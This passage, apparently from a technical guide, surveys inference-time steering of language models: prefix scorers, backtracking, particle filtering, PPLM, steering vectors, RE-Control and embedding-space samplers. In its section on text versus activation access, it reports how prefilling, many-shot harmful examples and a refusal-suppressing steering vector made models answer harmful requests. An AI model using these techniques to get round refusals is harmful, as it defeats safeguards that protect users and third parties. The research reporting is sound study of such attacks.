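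In *regression*, the base model writes the continuations, and a reward model or checker scores each finished answer. The scorer learns to predict that score from the prefix by minimizing squared error, which moves its prediction toward the average score for that prefix. Mudgal and colleagues proved, under regularity assumptions, that training on these noisy outcomes converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses exact values. The noise can still be large. If continuations of "The refund is possible" score 0.8 on average, a single one still scores 0 or 1, and the mean of 100 has a standard error of 0.04.

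*Temporal-difference learning* sets the training target from the scorer's own estimates one token later, instead of from a sampled ending. For "The refund is", the target would be the 0.44 from the refund table. Real rewards enter only at the ends of answers, and training gradually carries them back to earlier tokens. When Mudgal and colleagues trained scorers to predict response length, this method's predictions were much less noisy than those from regression. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, both methods picked the preferred finished answer about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training scores. That gap is a reason for deployers to keep the original reward model for judging finished answers.

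Rashid and colleagues give a prefix the score of its best possible completion, whereas Mudgal and colleagues use an average. Using the best completion would be useless for the shop, because all four words can lead to a reply without a promise and so would score 1.

*Token-level reward models* are language models. *PARM* (2025) describes the version GenARM introduced, in which an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities the reward model assigns to the answer's tokens. Training raises this sum for the preferred answer in each pair, and each token's log-probability is then that token's score. *UniARM* (2026) keeps this definition and extends it to several preferences at once.

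Some deployers already have a similar scorer without training one. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) scores a token by dividing its probability under a preference-tuned model by its probability under the same model before tuning. This ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a ratio of 100, though the token is improbable under both models. Berdoz and colleagues therefore exclude any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

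The scorer's output format affects how much computation it needs. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) contrasts scorers that take the prefix with one candidate token attached, and so need a pass for each candidate, with scorers that rate every possible next token in one pass. Rashid and colleagues used a one-pass scorer to cut the average generation time on a summarisation dataset from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

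### When the base model changes

Because $V$ averages over one model's continuations, a scorer's documentation should record the model, system prompt and sampling settings that produced its training samples. Suppose a new base model gives the same four probabilities but more often follows "possible" with "and we will pay it today", so the true score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The correct steered probability of "possible" is now 0.43, but steering with the old scorer still gives 0.55.

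Mudgal and colleagues trained scorers on the smallest PaLM 2 model and used them, without retraining, to steer two other PaLM 2 models. The results matched best-of-N in both cases. Models from one family probably continue text in similar ways, so this is only weak evidence that the scorers would work with another company's model. Yang and Klein's method also requires the new model to share the original model's tokenizer.

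Steering changes which prefixes the scorer has to score. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small average error on the base model's ordinary text does not guarantee good sampling. The scorer has to be accurate on text from the steered distribution, which the base model may rarely write. One remedy is to collect prefixes from a first round of steering, let the base model finish them, and add the results to the training data.

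### Reward models applied to fragments

A common shortcut is to score prefixes with a reward model trained on finished answers. That training did not constrain the model's scores for fragments, and Rashid and colleagues, citing their own earlier work, say those scores can be arbitrary. The model may give "The refund is possible" a low score because it is curt as a complete reply. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that cutting a good prefix off in the middle of a word can also lower its score.

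In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers with a known winner, cut both answers to the same length, and checked whether reward models still preferred the winner. The models did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. No scorer could reach 100%, since two answers may begin almost identically. At 5 tokens, the GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judges that stood in for human readers picked the eventual winner less than 45% of the time.

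*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more encouraging figures, with the correlation between partial and final rewards rising from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. These figures come from only 50 prompts, and a prefix that contains most of an answer will score much like the whole answer. Steering also depends on ranking continuations of the same prompt, which a correlation across different prompts doesn't test.

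Retraining on truncated pairs helps, but it assumes that the better answer also has the better beginning. Rashid and colleagues give a counterexample in which the best answer and two bad ones share an opening. The training data prefers the best answer to a mediocre one with a different opening, and the mediocre one to both bad ones. The shared opening wins only one of the three comparisons, so the trained scorer favors the other opening, which can't lead to the best answer. Xie and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping truncated pairs on which a reference reward model disagrees with the label and giving more weight to pairs on which the model is confident. Adding their scorer to existing search methods improved GPT-4's ratings by 3.6% to 10.3%.

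A calibration test can detect a bad scorer before deployment. The shop has the base model answer a few thousand new prompts, cuts the answers at 5, 20, 50 and 100 tokens, scores the prefixes and compares the scores with how the answers turned out. Of 200 five-token prefixes scored near 0.8, about 160 should end without a promise, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 11. If only 100 do, the scorer overrates short prefixes. Each length needs its own comparison, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the lengths are pooled. If the reward isn't a probability, the shop compares the predicted average with the actual average.

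A scorer can pass this test and still be useless. For example, it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every five-token prefix the overall average. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which the scorer lags one token behind. Its forecasts are right on average, but it gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so steering has no effect. The shop should also add several different next tokens to the same prefix, complete each resulting text many times, and check that the scorer ranks the tokens correctly.

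### How small errors grow

A prefix's correct score equals the average of the correct scores one step later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the shop's scorer gave "The refund is" 0.40 when the next-word scores average 0.44, the two values would differ by a factor of 1.1. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, call the largest such factor $1 + \varepsilon$, so here $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1. They prove that after $t$ steps of ordinary token-by-token steering, the output distribution is within $2t\varepsilon$ of the target in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. For a 300-step reply, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/600.

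An example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows that errors can build up, which an upper bound alone can't show. A model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the target is text without *c*. The scorer is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a small factor. With a factor of 1.1, steering picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 300 letters, this adds about 7 extra *a*'s, less than the usual random variation. Over 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the distribution of steered texts hardly overlaps with the target distribution.

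More computation can't always make up for a poor scorer. Zhu and Lu prove that in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and queries the scorer needs time that grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ for an answer of $T$ steps. At 300 steps, that expression is about 190 million when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and about 2 when $\varepsilon$ is 1/300.

Some scorers avoid the build-up of errors by construction. If $p$ is a model before preference tuning and $q$ is the same model afterwards, the ratio that Berdoz and colleagues use averages to 1 over next tokens drawn from $p$, because $\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)/p(v) = \sum_v q(v) = 1$. Its scores are therefore consistent with one another when it steers the untuned model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that length doesn't amplify the errors of a consistent scorer of this kind. They suggest this is why scorers derived from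 language models have often steered better token by token than scorers trained by regression.

### Backtracking and parallel drafts

Rohatgi and colleagues' own method, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. At each move, it either adds a token, with weight equal to the token's base probability times the new prefix's score, or removes the last token, with weight equal to the current prefix's score. Suppose the scorer gave "The refund is possible" 0.8, but the scores one token later average 0.2. The chance of deleting "possible" is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the later scores also averaged 0.8, the chance would be 50%. Unlike token-by-token steering, VGB can therefore use later scores to undo an earlier mistake.

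The guarantee requires an exact score for finished answers and prefix scores within a fixed factor of the truth. Given both, the finished answers come as close to the target as desired, and a longer answer doesn't make the errors worse. Small mismatches between neighbouring scores can multiply, so a factor of 1.1 at each of 300 steps comes to more than a trillion. A scorer that far off fails the VGB condition, so the guarantee doesn't contradict Zhu and Lu's lower bound.

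Backtracking is slow because the program moves backwards about half the time, even with a perfect scorer. The number of moves grows with at least the square of the length, which for a 300-token reply is 90,000 before constant factors. The experiments used small models and short texts. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote Python test cases, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 70 with backtracking and 92 with token-by-token steering. Two other measures showed no clear difference.

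*Particle filtering* uses the extra computation to write N drafts in parallel. After each step, it copies the drafts whose scores have risen and drops those whose scores have fallen. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that this method tolerates scorer errors under weaker conditions than backtracking does, and takes a number of parallel steps proportional to the answer's length. Their guarantee requires the number of drafts to grow with the square of the length, which is far more than people run in practice. They also prove that any method that chooses which drafts to keep without using later scores needs more drafts as answers get longer, even if every score is within a constant factor of the correct value.

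Zhu and Lu analyse a third correction, which works on complete answers. The program repeatedly writes a steered answer and decides whether to replace the current one with it. The probability of acceptance accounts for the final score and the adjustments made along the way. The remaining error shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds. The method needs only samples and scores, so it can work in whole sentences without logits.

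Whether a more accurate scorer helps depends on what the deployer wants. In a controlled test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, Golowich and colleagues found that scorer error predicted how far the output of particle filtering was from the target distribution. On most of the mathematics problems they tried next, filtering with 32 drafts beat best-of-32. When they varied the scorer on ten of these problems, less accurate versions often produced more correct answers. They suspect that a harsher scorer removes more wrong drafts but also some right ones, which does no harm when one correct answer is enough. The shop can therefore accept an overly strict scorer if it only needs one reply without a promise, but it needs accurate scores if it also wants replies as varied as the base model's own.

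## Steering through hidden states

A deployer who runs a model's weights can steer it by editing its hidden states or its cached keys and values before it scores the possible next tokens. An edit at an early layer passes through all the later ones, so unlike a ban on the word "guaranteed", it could in principle make promises less likely however they are worded.

### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

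PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, edits the cached keys and values. To generate one token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the base model forward and keeps the unmodified next-token distribution $p$ and the cache $H$.
2. It uses an attribute model to estimate how likely the text is to have the attribute, then works backwards through the base model to find how each cached number affects that estimate.
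3. It moves the cached numbers slightly in the direction that raises the estimate. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made 3 to 10 updates.
4. It runs the base model forward with the edited cache, which gives a new distribution $\tilde p$.
5. It combines $\tilde p$ with $p$ and samples the token.

The total edit $\Delta H$ starts at zero, and each update is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

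The step size $\alpha$ was 0.01 for most topics and 0.03 for sentiment. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's size affects the step. At $\gamma = 1$, the edit to each layer has length $\alpha$ regardless of the gradient's size.

Repeated updates of this kind soon produce text that satisfies the attribute model but reads as nonsense. PPLM has two safeguards against this. It adds a penalty to the same gradient for KL divergence between the modified and unmodified distributions, with a weight of 0.01. Then, in step 5, it samples from a fusion of the two:

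$$p_{\text{final}} \propto \tilde p^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g}$$

Values of $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. The fusion makes tokens that are improbable under the base model less likely without ruling them out. At $g = 0.9$, a token with a base-model probability of one in a million loses three quarters of its weight before rescaling, while one with a probability of 0.50 loses 7%.

The attribute model can be very small. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues added up the next-token probabilities of a list of words. For sentiment, they trained a single-layer classifier on the average of the base model's last-layer vectors. The classifier needs a vector for the next token, which the program hasn't chosen yet, so PPLM feeds the base model a probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings instead. This method looks only one token ahead, and PPLM later failed in Yang and Klein's tests on rhyming couplets.

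#### Results on GPT-2

The experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Human annotators judged whether each text had the attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. "Ranked" means the program generated several drafts, filtered out repetitive ones and chose among the rest by the attribute model's score.

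| Variant | On topic | Fluency | Perplexity | Right sentiment, by humans | Right sentiment, by a separate classifier | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Unsteered, ranked | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| PPLM | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| PPLM, ranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

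For topics, nearly all the gain came from editing the cache. GPT-2 seldom wrote about the chosen topic unprompted, so there were few good drafts to select by ranking. For sentiment, ranking alone did slightly better than editing alone and didn't reduce fluency. Editing lowered human-rated fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 but barely changed perplexity, so a deployer who tracked only perplexity would have missed the drop.

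Dathathri and colleagues also compared ranked PPLM with weighted decoding, which adjusts the output probabilities directly. PPLM scored higher on both topic (47.8% to 35.7%) and sentiment (61.1% to 18.9%), and they concluded that shifting hidden representations works better than reweighting the output. But their weighted-decoding baseline sampled from only five tokens at each step, so this is a weak test of reweighting in general.

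PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts that an attack had optimised to provoke toxic text. It also lowered the rate on two of three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, but on the third the rate rose from 8% to 10%.

#### Cost per token

Ordinary generation takes one forward pass per token. PPLM with a word list and three updates takes five forward and three backward passes per token: one forward pass for the unmodified distribution, one forward and one backward pass for each update, and a final forward pass. The sentiment classifier needs a second forward pass in each update to process the stand-in token, so ten updates bring the total to 22 forward and 10 backward passes. A 300-token reply then takes 9,600 passes instead of 300, and generating ten drafts for ranking takes ten times as many.

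This extra computation helps explain why PPLM is now mostly of historical interest. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) notes that researchers typically tested it and similar methods on small models such as GPT-2. Later methods still edit internal values but avoid the backward pass through the base model.

### Adding a fixed vector

A *steering vector* is a direction that the deployer computes once, before deployment, and adds to the hidden states at one layer during generation. The usual recipe starts with texts that show the attribute, $y^+$, and texts that lack it, $y^-$. Averaging the hidden state $h$ at the chosen layer over each set gives $\bar h_{+}$ and $\bar h_{-}$, and the vector is the difference between them:

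$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

During generation, the program replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is now the strength. For the shop, $y^+$ could be 50 replies without a promise and $y^-$ 50 replies with one. Whatever the two sets share cancels out in the subtraction, but any other difference between them stays in the vector. If the replies without promises are also shorter, adding the vector will shorten replies too. It is therefore safest to use pairs of replies, one with a promise and one without, that answer the same customer in nearly the same words.

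*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery et al., 2023) used this method with matched pairs and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. A positive strength increases the behaviour and a negative one reduces it. Other researchers edit only the latest token's hidden state, so a deployer who copies a published strength also has to copy the positions. The edit takes only one extra addition for each number in the hidden state.

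#### Choosing the layer and the strength

A fixed vector $v$ is least flexible when added just before the output layer. Adding $\alpha v$ there changes each token's logit by $\alpha\,w_i \cdot v$, where $w_i$ is that token's vector in the output layer. This change is the same for every prefix, so the method just gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed bias. At earlier layers, the effect depends on how the later layers combine the edit with the context.

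Published work hasn't established which earlier layer is best, though many researchers use the middle one. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested a range of layers and steering strengths on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and got the best results at layers 2 to 8, out of 32 or 42. The tasks were short, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, so the same layers may not suit a change of tone.

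Trying several layers is a better way to choose where to steer than picking the layer where the attribute is easiest to read. Nadaf tested the second approach with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which words that state makes most likely. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens didn't show the right answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only 3. When the lens did show the answer, it tended to do so only around layers 28 to 32, well past the best place to intervene.

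The shop could try all 64 combinations of eight layers and eight strengths on a set of tuning prompts, then measure the best one on new prompts, because the best of 64 results is partly luck. Nadaf's accuracies are the best across all layers and strengths, so they are somewhat inflated.

### RE-Control: optimising the hidden state at each step

A fixed vector changes the hidden state by the same amount whether or not the reply is heading towards a promise. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. Their method, RE-Control, trains a value function $V$ to predict the finished answer's reward from the current hidden state $s$. They sample answers from the base model, score each with a reward model and train $V$ by temporal-difference learning.

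At each token, an edit $u$ starts at zero and follows the slope of the value function:

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla_s V(s + u)$$

The program repeats this a set number of times and then generates the token from $s + u$. The aim is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty on the squared length of $u$. The update omits the penalty because taking only a few small steps also keeps $u$ small. Since $V$ is a separate network of two or three layers, the gradients pass only through it. The deployer therefore needs activation access to the base model but not gradient access.

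GPT-4 compared answers from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, with the preferred answers in a standard dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. It rated the unsteered model's answers better 57.6% of the time. Steering with a fixed vector raised this to 64.3%, and RE-Control raised it to 75.6%. Generating the answers took 0.60 hours without steering and 0.85 hours with RE-Control, compared with 32 and 47 hours for two methods that score candidate tokens. Much of that gap comes from slow scoring, which a one-pass scorer like that of Rashid and colleagues would speed up.

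In these experiments, Kong and colleagues edited only the last layer's hidden state. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) describes the edited vector as the one that the output layer multiplies to produce logits. An edit there happens after the current token's keys and values have been computed, so it affects later tokens only by changing which token is chosen. As tested, RE-Control is therefore closer to reweighting logits than to PPLM, although its adjustment varies with the context. The same paper reports 349,000 training prompts for one of RE-Control's datasets. With one 100-token answer per prompt and 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the stored hidden states would occupy about 286 gigabytes.

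*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) reports a rerun of RE-Control on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 100 gradient steps per token. Three judge models compared answers from RE-Control and from best-of-N with human-preferred answers on 1,000 test prompts. RE-Control won 85.5%, 84.0% and 73.1% of the comparisons, and best-of-N won 85.3%, 78.9% and 72.1%. Best-of-N, which needs only text access, was within about a point of RE-Control under two of the three judges.

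Pref-CTRL also trains the value function to score the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one. On answers to Reddit questions, this raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 66.8% to 73.5% with a Llama model as the judge, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

### When steering works

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The test covered 150 concepts, 50 prompts and dozens of steering strengths. A judge model sorted the answers into three groups: *under-steered*, where the concept is missing; *successful*, where the concept is present and the answer still addresses the prompt; and *over-steered*, where the answer no longer makes sense as a reply.

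As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, difference-of-means vectors succeeded 16% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. These averages include strengths that were bound to fail, so they understate what a tuned vector can do. But even the best single strength for all concepts had a low success rate, because each concept had its own workable range. For some concepts, the output went from unaffected to incoherent within a narrow range of strengths.

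Surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, were the hardest to steer. On Gemma 2 2B, for instance, steering succeeded 12% of the time for these features, 30% for discourse features such as including a warning, and 27% for personas and topics. A deployer who wants a particular format is therefore better off controlling the tokens directly. The shop's "makes no promises" is more like a discourse feature, so it may be somewhat easier to steer.

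Strengths also don't transfer between vectors. Fan and colleagues made a second set of vectors from the weights of linear classifiers, and on two of the models these needed strengths about 20 times higher for a similar effect. Recording the length of $\alpha v$ relative to that of a typical hidden state therefore makes more sense than recording $\alpha$ alone.

In Nadaf's experiments, steering worked best on tasks that the model already did well without it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. The vectors seem to have redirected existing abilities rather than added new ones. On the tasks where steering worked best, a vector computed from one wording lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy on other wordings.

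#### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Finding a good steering strength normally means generating and judging a full answer at every setting. To reduce this work, Fan and colleagues generate only the first few steered tokens, run the same tokens through the model without steering, and compare the two sets of hidden states at several layers. A decision-tree classifier then predicts which of the three outcomes will follow.

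For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) averaged about 0.8 across the three outcomes on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. The most useful signal was whether the hidden state had moved in the direction of the steering vector, and the first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information the classifier used. The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered, so it is more reliable for rejecting excessive strengths than for confirming a good one.

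A search that used the classifier to rank steering strengths, and generated up to 20 full answers per prompt, found a working strength in about 98% as many cases as exhaustive search did. It generated 11% as many tokens. The search still needs a judge to check the full answers, and training the classifier requires a large set of labelled examples.

### Failure signs and adjustments

| Sign | Likely cause | Adjustment |
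|---|---|---|
| The reply repeats words linked to the attribute | Steps are too large, or editing continues for too long | Reduce the step size, stop editing after about 20 tokens, or edit only the cache entries of the last 5 tokens |
| The reply is incoherent or ignores the customer's question | Strength is too high for this prompt | Lower the strength, search for one per prompt, or steer only on relevant prompts |
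| Nothing changes | The edit isn't running, the strength is too low, the layer is wrong, or the model lacks the ability | Check the hook, then raise the strength, then try other layers, then see whether the model can do the task when asked |
| The guide's score rises but readers see no improvement | The edit exploits errors in the guide | Take fewer or smaller steps, or retrain the guide on steered text |

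At a step size of 0.05, Dathathri and colleagues' science-steered continuation of "The potato" degenerated into repeating the word "experiment". At 0.03, one continuation was readable and another collapsed, so a single good sample doesn't show that a setting is safe. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens largely fixed the collapsed example, because the text was already about science by then and the base model could continue it without further steering.

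More optimisation can also make results worse before the text visibly breaks down. Ashrafi and colleagues got the highest average reward with a step size of 0.5 and 100 steps, and raising either one lowered the reward.

Steering only on relevant prompts limits the damage to other replies. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) describes conditional activation steering, which uses each input's hidden states to determine whether to apply the vector. The shop could use it to steer replies about refunds without steering replies about opening hours.

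### What a working vector says about the model

If a vector reduces promises, it is natural to conclude that it is the model's internal representation of promising. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue against this inference in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small edits, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ holds the slope of every logit with respect to every number in the hidden state. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, then $J v_0 = 0$ and

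$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ then steer identically, and no test of the output can show which one the model "really" uses.

The argument has a gap, because $J$ varies from prompt to prompt and a direction that has no effect for one prompt may matter for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments on two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, give mixed support. Adding a random perpendicular direction hardly changed how strongly classifiers detected the trait. But when that direction was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the logits by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had.

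Many different vectors can have the same effect on the attribute. Nadaf cites earlier work that found over 800 nearly perpendicular vectors for one behaviour. If several vectors reduce promises equally well, the shop should choose the one with the smallest side effects, measured by KL divergence from the base model on ordinary questions.

### Why these results don't carry over to text access

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt puts a model in exactly the same internal state as steering does. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, and each produces one set of hidden states. These sets are isolated points in a continuous space, so shifting one by a steering vector has zero probability of landing on another. Even if someone designs a vector to reach such a point at one token, the states almost surely diverge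 at the next. A team that stops an open model from making promises with a steering vector therefore can't assume that a prompt sent through a commercial API would work the same way.

The theorem alone implies little about behaviour. It applies equally to a vector too small to change a single word, and it doesn't rule out a prompt that produces nearly the same state. The experiments, on three models of about a billion parameters or less, give more practical evidence. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states worked on unsteered states but failed on steered ones from the first token. The closest prompt it found was usually the original, which produced unsteered answers.

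Mishra and colleagues also included up to 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, as it did under steering, but its hidden states moved further from those produced by steering. Prompting and steering can thus produce similar behaviour through different hidden states.

One of their comparisons directly measures how much the level of access matters. They tried 572 harmful requests in three ways: unaided, with the answer forced to begin with "Here" (a form of prefill), and with a steering vector that suppresses refusal.

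| Model | Unaided | Answer begins with "Here" | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same model, trained to resist internal tampering | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The figures are the share of requests the model answered, measured by searching for typical refusal phrases. On the ordinary model, prefill did almost as well as steering. On the hardened model, prefill had no effect, while steering still worked on nine requests in ten. Success with text access therefore can't be predicted from success with activation access, even on the same weights. If the shop develops its guide on an open model and later moves to Gemini 4, it can keep its test prompts and classifier for finished replies, but it has to find a new steering method and measure it from scratch.

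## Steering through embeddings

PPLM and its successors edit the base model's activations while it generates one token at a time. Another family of methods edits the text itself, starting from a rough version of the whole passage. These methods compute how each position affects the guide's score, then revise all the positions together. Because the guide always scores a complete passage, it can be an ordinary classifier of finished text.

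A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but text can't change by a tiny amount. "The refund is guaranteed" can become "The refund is possible", but no sentence lies one percent of the way between them. A *continuous relaxation* avoids this problem by replacing each token with a vector that can change smoothly. At the end, the program has to convert the vectors back into tokens, which causes much of the trouble with these methods.

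### COLD: soft sequences

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) represents a passage as a *soft sequence* $\tilde y$, which has one vector of logits over the vocabulary for each position. The softmax turns each vector into probabilities, and the base model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A position with probability 0.6 on "possible" and 0.4 on "denied" enters the model as 0.6 times the embedding of "possible" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "denied".

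An *energy function* scores the sequence, and lower is better:

$$E(\tilde y) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(\tilde y), \qquad p(\tilde y) = \frac{e^{-E(\tilde y)}}{Z}$$

Each $f_i$ measures one desired property, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. COLD's fluency term compares each position's probabilities with the base model's prediction from the soft tokens before it. If the terms were instead $\log p(y)$ and $r(y)/\beta$, COLD would have the same reward target $p^*$ that value functions approximate.

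The program then repeats the update

$$\tilde y \leftarrow \tilde y - \eta\,\nabla_{\tilde y} E(\tilde y) + \epsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise. Without the noise, the sequence would slide into the nearest low-energy point and stay there. With the right amount, a procedure known as *Langevin dynamics*, it visits sequences in proportion to $e^{-E}$. Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 steps and reduced the noise in stages from 1 to 0.01.

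Picking the most probable token at each position separately can produce nonsense. If a soft sequence is halfway between "is not possible" and "is possible now", its second position is split between "not" and "possible", and its third between "possible" and "now", so the result could be "is possible possible". COLD therefore converts the soft sequence to text from left to right. At each position, it takes the base model's k most likely next tokens, given the tokens already chosen, and keeps the one with the highest soft logit.

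In a test where GPT-2 XL had to write a sentence containing four or five given words, COLD included 4.24 of them on average, while a search method built for the task included 3.30. Human raters found COLD's sentences less fluent, scoring them 2.07 out of 3, compared with 2.53 for the search method. COLD took 33.6 seconds per sample to rewrite one sentence of a story. Mix and Match, an editing method that doesn't use gradients, took about as long with a model less than a quarter of the size.

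### MuCoLa: moving through the embedding table

COLD stores one number per vocabulary entry at every position. MuCoLa, introduced in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022), stores a vector the size of an embedding instead. For GPT-2 Large, that means 1,280 numbers per position rather than 50,257. MuCoLa could handle passages of up to 500 tokens, while a version with vocabulary-sized vectors ran out of memory beyond 20.

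MuCoLa starts from random tokens and makes up to 250 updates to their embeddings $\tilde e$:

$$\tilde e \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf E}\left(\tilde e - \eta\,\nabla_{\tilde e}\mathcal E(\tilde e) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\,z\right)$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise, and $\beta$ sets its strength and shrinks over time. The projection replaces each vector with the nearest row of the embedding table $\mathbf E$ by straight-line distance, so every step ends with the embeddings of real tokens. When Kumar and colleagues left out the projection, most low-energy results were garbled text.

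The energy uses thresholds instead of fixed weights. Let $f_i$ now measure how badly the text violates a constraint, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the most the deployer will accept:

$$\mathcal E(y) = -\log P(y) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\epsilon_i - f_i(y)), \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i + \alpha\,(f_i(y) - \epsilon_i)\right)$$

Suppose the shop accepts at most a 0.1 probability that a reply contains a promise. While the classifier scores the draft at 0.6, the weight $\lambda$ rises by $0.5\alpha$ at each step, penalising promises more heavily. Once the draft scores 0.05, the weight falls by $0.05\alpha$ per step towards zero, where only the base model's log-probability counts. The shop can therefore set a limit it understands instead of tuning a weight.

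These methods tie the guide closely to the base model. COLD's guide receives probabilities over tokens, so it needs the same vocabulary as the base model but can use its own embeddings. MuCoLa's guide receives the embedding vectors themselves, so it must use the base model's embedding table. Kumar and colleagues had to fine-tune their RoBERTa classifier to work with GPT-2 Large's embeddings. If the shop switched to a base model with a different table, it would have to retrain its classifier even if the definition of a promise stayed the same.

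### Why good vectors can give bad text

Projection keeps MuCoLa on real tokens, but it also discards small steps. If "guaranteed" and "possible" were one unit apart, with no other token nearby, a move of 0.4 towards "possible" would be returned to "guaranteed", while a move of 0.6 would change the word. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that neither COLD nor MuCoLa settles on its intended distribution, however long it runs. In a two-word language small enough to calculate exactly, COLD ended far from the target, while MuCoLa came close at some step sizes but never reached it.

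Du and colleagues' own samplers propose changes directly among real tokens, using the gradient to predict which replacements will lower the energy. An accept-or-reject step then corrects for errors in the prediction. They tested several methods on writing restaurant reviews about a given type of food, with 140 sentences of 20 tokens each:

| Method | On target | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 12% | 5.1 |
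| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 |
| Corrected sampler | 99% | 5.2 |

The sample is small, but the gap in perplexity suggests that inaccurate sampling, not the constraint, caused much of MuCoLa's poor fluency.

Even a correct sampler can *mix* slowly, taking many steps before the text no longer depends on its starting point. Du and colleagues prove that for one simple family of distributions, their sampler without the correction approaches the target only as its step size shrinks, while the number of steps it needs grows exponentially. Kumar and colleagues also cite slow mixing as a reason to avoid logit vectors. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, add that Langevin dynamics is sensitive to the step size, noise and number of steps. They instead search a much smaller space of vectors, but this requires retraining part of the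 base model.

Meeting the constraint doesn't guarantee readable text. In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) found that MuCoLa and COLD included the required keyword every time, but with perplexities of 475 and 242 respectively. Their own method included it 99% of the time with a perplexity of 23. Kumar and colleagues had reported a perplexity of 23.5 for MuCoLa on a different keyword test, so MuCoLa's settings may have been poorly suited to the later test.

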